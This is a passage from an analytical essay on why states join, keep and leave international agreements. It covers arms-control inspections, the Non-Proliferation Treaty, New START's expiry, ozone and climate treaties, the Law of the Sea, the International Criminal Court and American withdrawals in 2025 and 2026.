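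Suppose, for illustration, that the disputed stakes yield 10 units a round, which are worth a total of 100 at *d* = 0.9. A war now would leave the monitoring state with 60 and the other with 30, so *S* is 10. With the new weapons, the other state would get 70 from a war, so *G* is 40. If an attempt costs 1 unit and has a 20 percent chance of success, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 6.2. The agreement then holds without inspectors if the monitoring state's satellites and spies can detect at least 61 percent of failed attempts.

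Suppose instead that satellites and spies detect only 40 percent, that inspectors would raise the figure to 75 percent, and that what the inspectors see would improve the monitoring state's result in a war from 60 units to 65 and reduce the other state's from 30 to 25. The monitoring state could then take this round's 10 units and attack in the next round, which is worth 10 + 0.9 × 65 = 68.5. The inspected state could expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth 33.2. These add up to more than 100, so no division can satisfy both states, even though detection is good enough. If inspection improved the monitoring state's result only to 62 and reduced the other state's only to 28, the two alternatives would add up to 99 and an agreement would be possible.

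The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. That conclusion depends on the generous assumptions that monitoring costs nothing and never mistakes compliance for cheating. The model therefore leaves out the false alarms that make real governments hesitate.

It also implies that some weapons are much easier to limit than others. Warships are large, slow to build and easy to tell apart from civilian ships, while cyber weapons are none of these things. A ban on producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium for bombs needs inspectors at a few big plants, but a ban on turning that material into bombs would need them at many military bases, where they could also learn a lot that has nothing to do with the ban.

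### Evidence from three periods

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. The British Admiralty considered inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary," because no one could build a battleship in secret. But aircraft factories could switch from civil to military production, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. France wanted inspections for any limits on these forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. That would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise in the 1925 Locarno treaty to help defend it against Germany.

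After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. That office also hid the weapons programmes, so inspectors could not investigate it without learning how to reach him. He had good reason to fear this, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

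Iraq clearly illustrates the danger of inspections but is a weaker test of whether that danger prevented an agreement. In 1998 Congress made removing Saddam Hussein official American policy. If the United States wanted him gone regardless of what weapons he had, even perfect inspections might not have satisfied it.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on freezing their missile forces, but in 1972 they agreed on similar limits in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). According to Coe and Vaynman, the later agreement was possible because better satellites let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory.

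Satellites could not reliably find medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, so verifying a ban on them required inspectors. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed that inspectors be allowed to visit any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept their own proposal either. In a second round of talks, begun in 1985, the Americans proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor could recognize banned missiles leaving the plant and would not reveal the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

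Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985. Soviet leaders then concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The new procedures and the new leadership came at the same time, so the case does not show how much each contributed.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. The inspection problem did not necessarily cause all of that spending. States may also reject limits because they expect to win the race, or accept them to gain an edge. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) found that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The Soviet Union already had missile defences around Moscow, while Congress was reluctant to pay for American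 ones.

### What the major powers did

The table covers the six states counted here as major powers. The years in the first column are when the treaties opened for signature.

| Treaty | Major powers that joined | Main breaches or disputes | Exit or present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States, Britain, France | Japan, also a member, hid violations | Japan gave notice in December 1934; expired at the end of 1936 |
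| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, India | Fallout from some underground tests crossed borders | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | All but India; China and France joined in 1992 | Other members accuse the nuclear powers of neglecting disarmament | In force; no major power has left |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All; China and France joined in 1984 | Russia admitted in 1992 to a secret Soviet weapons programme | In force; no major power has left |
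| ABM Treaty, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that one of its radars broke the treaty | The United States left in June 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile; Russia denied it | The United States left in August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | United States, Russia, Britain, France | Russia and the United States restricted each other's observation flights | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 |
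| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All | Britain and others blamed Russia for nerve-agent poisonings in 2018 and 2020; Russia denied it | In force; no major power has left |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Britain, France and Russia ratified; the United States and China only signed; India did neither | The United States accuses China of secret tests; China denies it | Not in force; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
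| New START, 2010 | United States, Russia | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The major powers have stayed in the treaties in force that are open to all states, while most of the agreements among a few rivals have ended. One reason is that some of the open treaties require the major powers to give up little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five of them keep their nuclear weapons, at least for the time being. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention banning them existed, and the convention has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they would endanger defence and company secrets without catching cheats, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

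The Chemical Weapons Convention is an important exception because it required a great deal of its members, who destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023. The convention's own inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. Hosts are allowed to cover sensitive equipment, and most of the plants hold few military secrets, so inspecting them poses less of a security risk than inspecting a missile base. Still, no member has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country.

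Breaches did not usually end these agreements quickly. The United States stayed in the INF Treaty for about five years after accusing Russia of breaking it. Critics of arms control regard such patience as a weakness. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American research organization, argues that Washington keeps following agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process. Keohane would expect some patience, because a flawed institution may be better than none. Which view is right depends on whether the United States gained anything from staying. It kept the right to build the banned missiles later, and Russia took the blame. But Russia was deploying its own missiles in the meantime.

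### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two groups. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate on disarmament. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. An Argentine critic called this "the disarmament of the disarmed," according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. Even so, the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and by 2018 it had 190 adherents, according to NATO (2018).

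The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Each declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declared amounts with their own measurements. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. The agency aims to notice promptly if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, goes missing. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. Many members have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice.

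Coe and Vaynman suggest that an independent inspectorate can ease the inspection problem if it tells other states only whether a country is complying. But the inspected country has to trust the inspectorate to keep everything else secret. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had inspected, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The attackers may well have found the sites through their own intelligence, but a government in Iran's position will be reluctant to assume that they did.

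The agency also depends on others to act on what it finds. It can report a breach to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognized nuclear powers has a veto.

### How the United States and the Soviet Union imposed the treaty

Fear of relative losses, which normally discourages bitter rivals from cooperating, led the two superpowers to cooperate on arms control because both would lose influence if other states acquired nuclear weapons. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because they feared such challenges could lead to war between them.

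The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. The United States dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force that would have included West Germany, and the Soviet Union accepted the American weapons already stationed in Europe. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The major powers then used their influence over other states. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to give up a secret weapons programme. In 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. The Soviet government told the Americans, and Western pressure stopped the test. South Africa built six bombs anyway, but it dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

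Much of this looks more like a cartel than a bargain among equals, and Coe and Vaynman titled an earlier article *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Keohane's theory can accommodate a cartel, but it explains less well why the cartel's targets joined. Many of them had no plans to build a bomb and welcomed their neighbours' promise not to build one. Others would have lost an ally or access to nuclear fuel if they had refused, which fits Gruber's account of states that join because their alternatives have worsened.

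### Why India stayed out and North Korea left

China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. India asked the existing nuclear powers for protection against a nuclear attack but did not get a guarantee it considered reliable. Because India had not tested a bomb before 1967, it could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty only by giving up the option of building nuclear weapons, while China kept its own. India objected that this was discriminatory, but its security problem alone would have been reason enough to refuse.

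India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls, and India found it much harder to buy nuclear equipment and fuel. After further tests in 1998, India was openly a nuclear power. In 2008 the United States, which by then wanted India as a partner against China, persuaded the suppliers to let India buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After decades of restricted nuclear trade, India had obtained one of the main benefits of treaty membership while keeping its weapons.

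North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying nuclear reactors. It delayed inspections until 1992, when the IAEA's measurements suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea instead gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors.

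That agreement broke down after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Soviet Union, which had offered the original inducement, no longer existed, and inspections had turned membership into a source of danger for the government. North Korea was the only state to leave during the treaty's first 50 years, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

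### Whether the treaty worked

*Explaining the non-proliferation regime* (Smith, 1987) argued that the regime was hard for both of the main theories of the time to explain. Under hegemonic stability theory, it should have weakened as the United States lost its near-monopoly of nuclear exports, but other suppliers entered the market during the 1970s and then tightened their rules together. Keohane's theory takes states' interests as given, but many governments had to work out whether a bomb would make them safer. Smith concluded that power and selfish interest were not enough to explain the regime, and that scholars should pay more attention to knowledge and learning.

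Sweden's history supports Smith's argument. The country studied nuclear weapons seriously in the 1950s but decided in the 1960s that having them would make it a target. The argument is harder to apply to South Korea, where American pressure seems to have mattered more than a new understanding of the bomb. Smith probably underestimated how much self-interest could explain, since the two superpowers had reason to maintain the treaty to protect their own advantage, even as the American share of the market shrank.

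Studies disagree on whether the treaty itself prevented proliferation. Of 13 statistical studies that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. They face the same selection problem as studies of the IMF's Article VIII, and it is more severe because a government that wants a bomb will try to hide its intention.

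Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to overcome this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. Non-members had an estimated 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons each year, compared with 1.14 percent for members, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between the groups would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

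The estimate is the best available, but the hidden differences could be large because governments conceal the intentions that matter most. There were also few nuclear programmes to study, and historians disagree about when some of them began and ended. The pressure that brought South Korea into the treaty would have discouraged it from building a bomb in any case, so matching cannot fully separate the effect of membership from that of an ally's threats. The treaty almost certainly reduced proliferation, if only because inspections made secret programmes riskier, but the sixfold figure may exaggerate its separate effect.

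### What followed New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for on-site inspections, which stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, saying it could not admit American inspectors while the United States and NATO were seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits.

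In September 2025 Russian President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), President Trump ignored the offer and argued that a new treaty should include China. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. The two sides agreed in Abu Dhabi that talks should start soon, but in late September the Kremlin still said they should have begun "yesterday" (antiwar.com, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

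The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no limits on weapons or steps toward such limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the statement also had no timetable and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply. More encouragingly, President Xi Jinping did not repeat in his own remarks China's usual condition that the other two countries first make deep cuts.

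China's build-up helps explain why the United States did not try to keep New START. China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by early 2026, and experts expect about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes a senior American official calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate." Russia replied that Britain and France should also be included.

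Snidal found that concern about relative gains matters less as the number of states grows, but with arms limits it can matter more. Two countries that sign a trade agreement usually gain on those left out, but two that limit their weapons may fall behind a rival that does not. A third strong power therefore makes a two-party treaty less attractive. A three-party treaty is hard to design because equal limits would let China catch up, while unequal ones would require it to accept a permanently smaller arsenal.

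### The withdrawals from the mine ban

Canada and other mostly smaller states led the negotiations for the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries became parties, including Britain and France, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not join.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia, which has laid mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. They argued that they could no longer give up a weapon that would help them slow an invasion. Ukraine, also a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the treaty does not allow suspension, and a withdrawal by a state in an armed conflict does not take effect until the fighting ends.

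Members of this convention give up mines whether or not their enemies do. They may value the protection of civilians, but their membership does not restrain Russia, so Russian restraint could not be a reason to stay. The convention also has few links to other agreements that the five states needed, and they lost little by leaving, apart from facing criticism. This fits Keohane's expectation that states leave mostly where they lose little. Norway, another NATO member that borders Russia, stayed. Its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, but its decision shows that the threat alone did not determine which states left.

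### Whether earlier treaties supported later ones

Arms control negotiators relied heavily on existing agencies and procedures. They gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections to an existing agency, and they used the INF Treaty's procedures in START, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons. START took nine years to negotiate, while New START, which replaced it and borrowed much of its system for counting and inspecting weapons, took about one. Experience with the older treaty clearly saved work, but it does not explain the whole difference, because relations were also better in 2009 than in 1982.

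The nuclear treaties also refer to one another's aims. European Leadership Network's *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2026) points out that the treaty's preamble includes the goal of banning all nuclear tests. When members extended the treaty in 1995, they made a complete test ban and an end to the production of material for bombs their next priorities, but they achieved neither. Arms Control Today's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2017) attributed the test ban's failure to enter into force to eight states whose ratification it still needed. Most states were willing to accept the ban, but it could not take effect without the consent of those with most to lose.

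The collapse of one arms control treaty sometimes undermines others linked to it. In June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. Russia had made its ratification of START II conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. In 2023, it withdrew its ratification of the test ban to match the American position. Russia also ended its cooperation under New START because of the war in Ukraine, a conflict unrelated to warhead limits.

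Keohane's claim therefore explains how states make arms control agreements better than it explains whether they keep them. The ABM Treaty remained in force for ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and New START lasted through nearly four years of war in Ukraine, so these institutions did not collapse as soon as power or relations changed. But each treaty ended once the United States decided that other countries' weapons mattered more than Russian restraint. It was concerned about missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran in the case of the ABM Treaty, and about China's arsenal in the case of New START.

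## Environmental, health and legal institutions, and why states leave

The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice, but it has never left the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Both problems come from gases that spread around the world. In both cases, negotiators began with a framework convention that required little more than research and reporting, then added binding limits a few years later. Both fields therefore had an older institution to build on, so the part of Keohane's claim about existing institutions cannot explain the difference. Issue density cannot explain it either, because climate policy is the much denser field. It affects energy, farming, transport and trade, while ozone policy concerned a small group of chemicals.

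### Why the ozone treaties won every major power

The Vienna Convention of 1985 set up the framework for protecting the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1999. In 1990 the members agreed to give them up. A few firms made most of the world's supply. The largest, the American company DuPont, announced its support for international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes.

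The United States also stood to gain even if no other country acted. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares the country's costs and benefits. It uses official American estimates for ozone, and estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first climate agreement with binding limits.

| American policy | Benefit to the United States ($ billion) | Cost | Net result |
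|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with the other members | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same cuts, alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol, with the other members | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The same cuts, alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

By these figures, a dollar spent on protecting the ozone layer returned about $65 in benefits to the United States if it acted alone and $170 if the others joined in, so it had no incentive to cheat. A dollar spent on Kyoto returned about 4 cents.

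Most of the ozone protocol's benefit comes from the value officials placed on preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them generations away. Even if they overstated that value tenfold, the protocol's benefits would still have far exceeded its costs. The Kyoto result is less certain. In 1998 the White House's economic advisers estimated the yearly cost at only $7 billion to $12 billion, assuming countries could trade emission permits widely.

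The protocol gave other countries, whose reasons to act were weaker, a further incentive by barring members from trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with non-members. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that such a ban becomes more effective as membership grows. Suppose a country has ten equal trading partners, the required cuts cost it 4 units, and it loses 1 unit for each partner on the other side of the ban. If seven partners are members, it loses 7 units by staying out and 7 by joining (4 for the cuts and 3 in lost trade). If eight are members, it loses 8 by staying out and only 6 by joining. It therefore joins, which makes membership more attractive to the next country.

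To draw in hesitant states, the members also created a fund in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the example, a fund that paid for the cuts would lower the number of members needed from eight to six.

Compliance was also easy to verify. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and air samples from South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell. Monitoring the ozone treaties through air samples did not risk exposing information about military bases, which is the problem that has made arms inspections so difficult.

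### Why Kyoto and Paris did not hold the United States

The Kyoto Protocol set emissions limits for industrial countries but none for China or India. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such agreement five months before the negotiators finished. President Clinton signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol included no trade ban, and one would have been hard to design because almost every product is made using fossil fuel.

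Linking the Kyoto Protocol to trade helped bring it into force without the United States. The protocol then needed Russia's ratification, which came in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. But this kind of bargain worked only once, with Russia. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, gave notice of withdrawal in 2011 and left the following year.

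The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided Kyoto's problem by letting each government set its own target. Members must submit their targets and report on them, but the agreement does not oblige them to meet them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), which surveys how earlier treaties end, reports that new targets were due in February 2025 and that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September.

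Keohane's rule that states join when they expect to gain explains the American decisions on ozone and Kyoto well, but those on Paris less well. Within ten years, Barack Obama joined, Donald Trump left, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again, though the country's interest in a stable climate did not reverse each time. Paris requires so little that membership is a small burden and leaving brings little relief, so presidents could decide according to what their supporters wanted.

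### Following the Law of the Sea from outside

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has about 170 parties, including every major power except the United States. Ronald Reagan objected in 1982 to its rules on deep-sea mining, which would have made companies share revenue and technology through an International Seabed Authority. A 1994 agreement removed most of the terms he objected to, but the Senate has still not approved the convention.

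The United States gets much of what it wants from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea without joining it. It treats the convention's navigation rules as customary law, which binds all states, and its navy relies on them every day. In 1983 it claimed exclusive economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from its coasts, as the convention allows. In 2023 it used the convention's formula to claim about a million square kilometres of seabed beyond that line. As an outsider it cannot bring cases under the convention or vote in the Seabed Authority, but so far these losses have been modest.

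A state can value most of an institution's rules without accepting all of them. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law, bypassing the International Seabed Authority. Members had created the Authority to prevent such unilateral mining, and China and others protested. A state outside the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea can choose which of its rules to follow, but members have little such freedom because the convention allows almost no reservations.

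China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996 but refused to accept a tribunal's 2016 ruling that its claims to most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. The United States has not joined the convention, yet it has followed the navigation rules more closely than China has.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences when national courts fail to. The United States and China voted against its founding treaty in 1998, and India abstained. The United States and Russia later signed the treaty but never ratified it, and both have since renounced their signatures.

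The United States, China, Russia and India do not object to the International Criminal Court when it tries other countries' citizens. The UN Security Council can refer a situation to the court even if the country concerned has not joined the court. All four countries sat on the Council in February 2011, when it voted unanimously to refer Libya.

Staying out does not fully protect a state's citizens, because the court claims jurisdiction over anyone who commits these crimes on a member's territory. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, and one for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2024. The Biden administration shared evidence against Russians with the court. The Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

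The United States benefits from the rules of the Law of the Sea Convention without being a member. It wants the International Criminal Court's rules to apply to others, and sees their application to Americans as the main drawback. Joining the court would expose Americans to those rules more and add little, since the United States, as a permanent member of the Security Council, can already help decide which cases in non-member states the court pursues.

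Britain and France also hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council and send troops abroad, yet both joined the International Criminal Court (ICC). France used a clause that exempted its citizens from war crimes charges at the court for seven years. Both countries could expect their own courts to handle most accusations, which prevents the ICC from taking those cases. In 2020 the ICC prosecutor closed an examination of British conduct in Iraq without opening an investigation. British and French membership suggests that great-power status alone does not determine whether a state joins, though neither country fights as many wars as the United States.

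Interdependence between states explains little about which ones joined the International Criminal Court. Beth Simmons and Allison Danner found in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010) that the states that joined most readily were either peaceful democracies with little to fear or undemocratic states with weak courts and recent civil wars. Governments in the second group could use membership to make a promise of restraint more believable. This group resembles the new democracies that wanted a strong European human rights court.

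### How often states leave, and which ones

Exits attract attention partly because they are rare. From 1945 to 2010, governments ratified multilateral treaties more than 74,000 times and withdrew unilaterally fewer than 600 times. For organizations, the best data come from the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, who searched news archives for exits from 534 formal bodies. *Exiting an international organization*, published in Good Authority, reports that they found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, involving 127 countries but only 90 of the organizations. Withdrawals have averaged three or four a year for a century and have not become more common, even though states now hold far more memberships.

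The United States has made 18 exits over the whole period, more than any other country since 1945. Between the Second World War and 2020, Democratic administrations withdrew seven times and Republican ones six.

A government is more likely to withdraw from an international organization when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members or when its power is declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, use bargaining to explain the effect of declining power. A declining state expects to have less influence later, so it presses its demands now, while a rising state can wait.

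Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset*, which covers more than formal withdrawals, lists more than 160 occasions between 1945 and 2024 when the United States ended its support for an agreement or organization. Heinkelmann-Wild finds that these were not confined to periods of relative decline or to unilateralist presidents. Decline may still matter for the average country and for formal membership, even if it does not explain every case in which the United States ended its support.

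Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no consistent link between withdrawal and nationalist or populist governments, which complain about international organizations more than they leave them. Seung-Whan Choi re-examined the question in 2022 and concluded that nationalism does matter. Researchers also disagree about whether states are more likely to leave powerful organizations. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites one study that found they are and another that found no relationship.

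Countries did not become more likely to leave international organizations as their economies became more connected with the rest of the world. This counts against the idea that globalization causes a general retreat from them. But it is too weak to confirm Keohane's theory, which implies that interdependence should make states less likely to leave.

*The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) argues that treaties made by overwhelming consensus have often proved fragile, while those that followed bitter disputes have often lasted. The Montreal Protocol is an exception, since the US Senate approved it by 83 votes to none and, according to Finke, no country has ever left it.

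### Withdrawal clauses

Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, drew a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty register and found that the average one has a withdrawal clause. Most also expire after a fixed time, including more than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. She regards such terms as insurance that makes a government more willing to sign when it is unsure how an agreement will turn out.

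Voting rules provide some support for the insurance argument. A state with a veto has less need for an exit clause, and among organizations founded between 1945 and 2014, these clauses are more common where members can be outvoted than where every decision needs unanimity.

If a treaty permits withdrawal but sets no notice period, the default under international law is twelve months. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) report in *Exit Clauses* that more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample set a different period. Finke calculates that a four-month notice period would fall at the 28th percentile of the 86 periods in Koremenos and Nau's study of these clauses, *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so most of those periods are longer than four months.

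Whether an exit matters can depend on how long a state must wait to leave. Under the Paris Agreement, no member could give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect, and it then had to wait another year. Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost. The United States was outside the agreement for 107 days. By 2025 the three-year bar had expired, so the second withdrawal took one year.

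### Exit as bargaining

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argues in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that a state that gives notice of withdrawal may want better terms more than it wants to leave. Threatening to withdraw can give a dissatisfied member more influence over the rules, and withdrawing can let it build a rival institution with like-minded states. An exit clause may therefore help keep a treaty in line with what its members want, even though it makes the treaty easier to leave.

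Suppose a government values its current membership at 10 units, membership with its proposed reforms at 14, and leaving at 6. A threat to leave that it would carry out is worth making only if the chance that the others accept the reforms is above 50 percent. If the government could rejoin later on reasonable terms, leaving might be worth 8, and a chance of just over a third would justify the threat. Under the 50 percent threshold, a state whose chance is 60 percent today but will fall to 40 percent as its power declines should make the threat now, which matches the pattern in the withdrawal data.

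States have sometimes won changes by threatening to leave an institution. In 2018 the first Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union. It cancelled the withdrawal after winning changes to the rates that had favoured parcels from China. In 1959 Britain, Japan and the Netherlands threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission over quotas. The commission adjusted its policy, Britain and Japan stayed, and the Netherlands left but came back in 1962.

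Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments wanted to negotiate change in two-thirds of withdrawals, that they carry out only about one in ten threats to withdraw, and that half of those who leave eventually return. The one-in-ten figure may not hold everywhere, since Pawel Tverskoi counted more than 120 withdrawal threats and more than 50 exits in 73 regional organizations, although some exits may not have followed a threat.

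A state may rejoin an institution for reasons other than reform, so its return is not strong evidence that it left to bargain. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organization, in 1984 and rejoined in 2003. UNESCO had reformed its budget and hiring by then, but the Bush administration also wanted international support for the war in Iraq. Stated motives are unreliable too, because a government that just wants to leave can say it hoped for reform.

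States that leave international organizations face penalties, which discourages empty threats to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) found in *Exit from International Organizations* that firms that rate political risk tend to downgrade a country after it leaves, that other governments sign fewer treaties with it, and that it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council. The last penalty does not apply to the United States, which has a permanent seat.

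### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Trump began four major withdrawals in his second term, and two were legally complete by December 2026.

| Institution | American decision | Effect | Earlier exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) | January 2025 | Left on 22 January 2026 | Notice in 2020, cancelled in 2021 |
| Paris Agreement | January 2025 | Left on 27 January 2026 | November 2020 to February 2021 |
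| UNESCO | July 2025 | Due on 31 December 2026 | 1984 to 2003; 2018 to 2023 |
| UN climate convention | January 2026 | Requires a year's notice, so not before January 2027 | None |

The climate convention is one of the 66 bodies covered by the US withdrawal order of 7 January 2026. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. They range from the main scientific panel on climate change to the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. For the UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The order also states that the president's review is still under way.

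The legal change is smaller than the total of 66 implies, because only six of the 66 are formal organizations by the usual definition. The United States belongs to about 90 such organizations. At least two of the others, the UN University and a board of UN agency heads, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up. Six exits would still be unprecedented, because the United States had never left more than two formal organizations in one year.

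Trump's choices match the main predictors fairly well. The United States has moved away from most other governments on climate, human rights and arms control, and its power has declined relative to China's. The bargaining account fits less well, because the order contains no demands for reforms that would bring the United States back to any of the 66 bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas themselves suggest that the order was partly meant to please voters.

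Keohane would expect a state to leave institutions when it loses little by doing so, and much of the list is small bodies that fit this description. Trump did not leave the United Nations or the World Bank, and the French research institute IDDRI observed that the United States stayed where its economic interests lay. But a Realist can explain this equally well, since the United States has a veto in the Security Council and the largest vote in the World Bank. The ozone treaties are a better test of the two explanations, because the United States has no veto over them and they are still not on the list.

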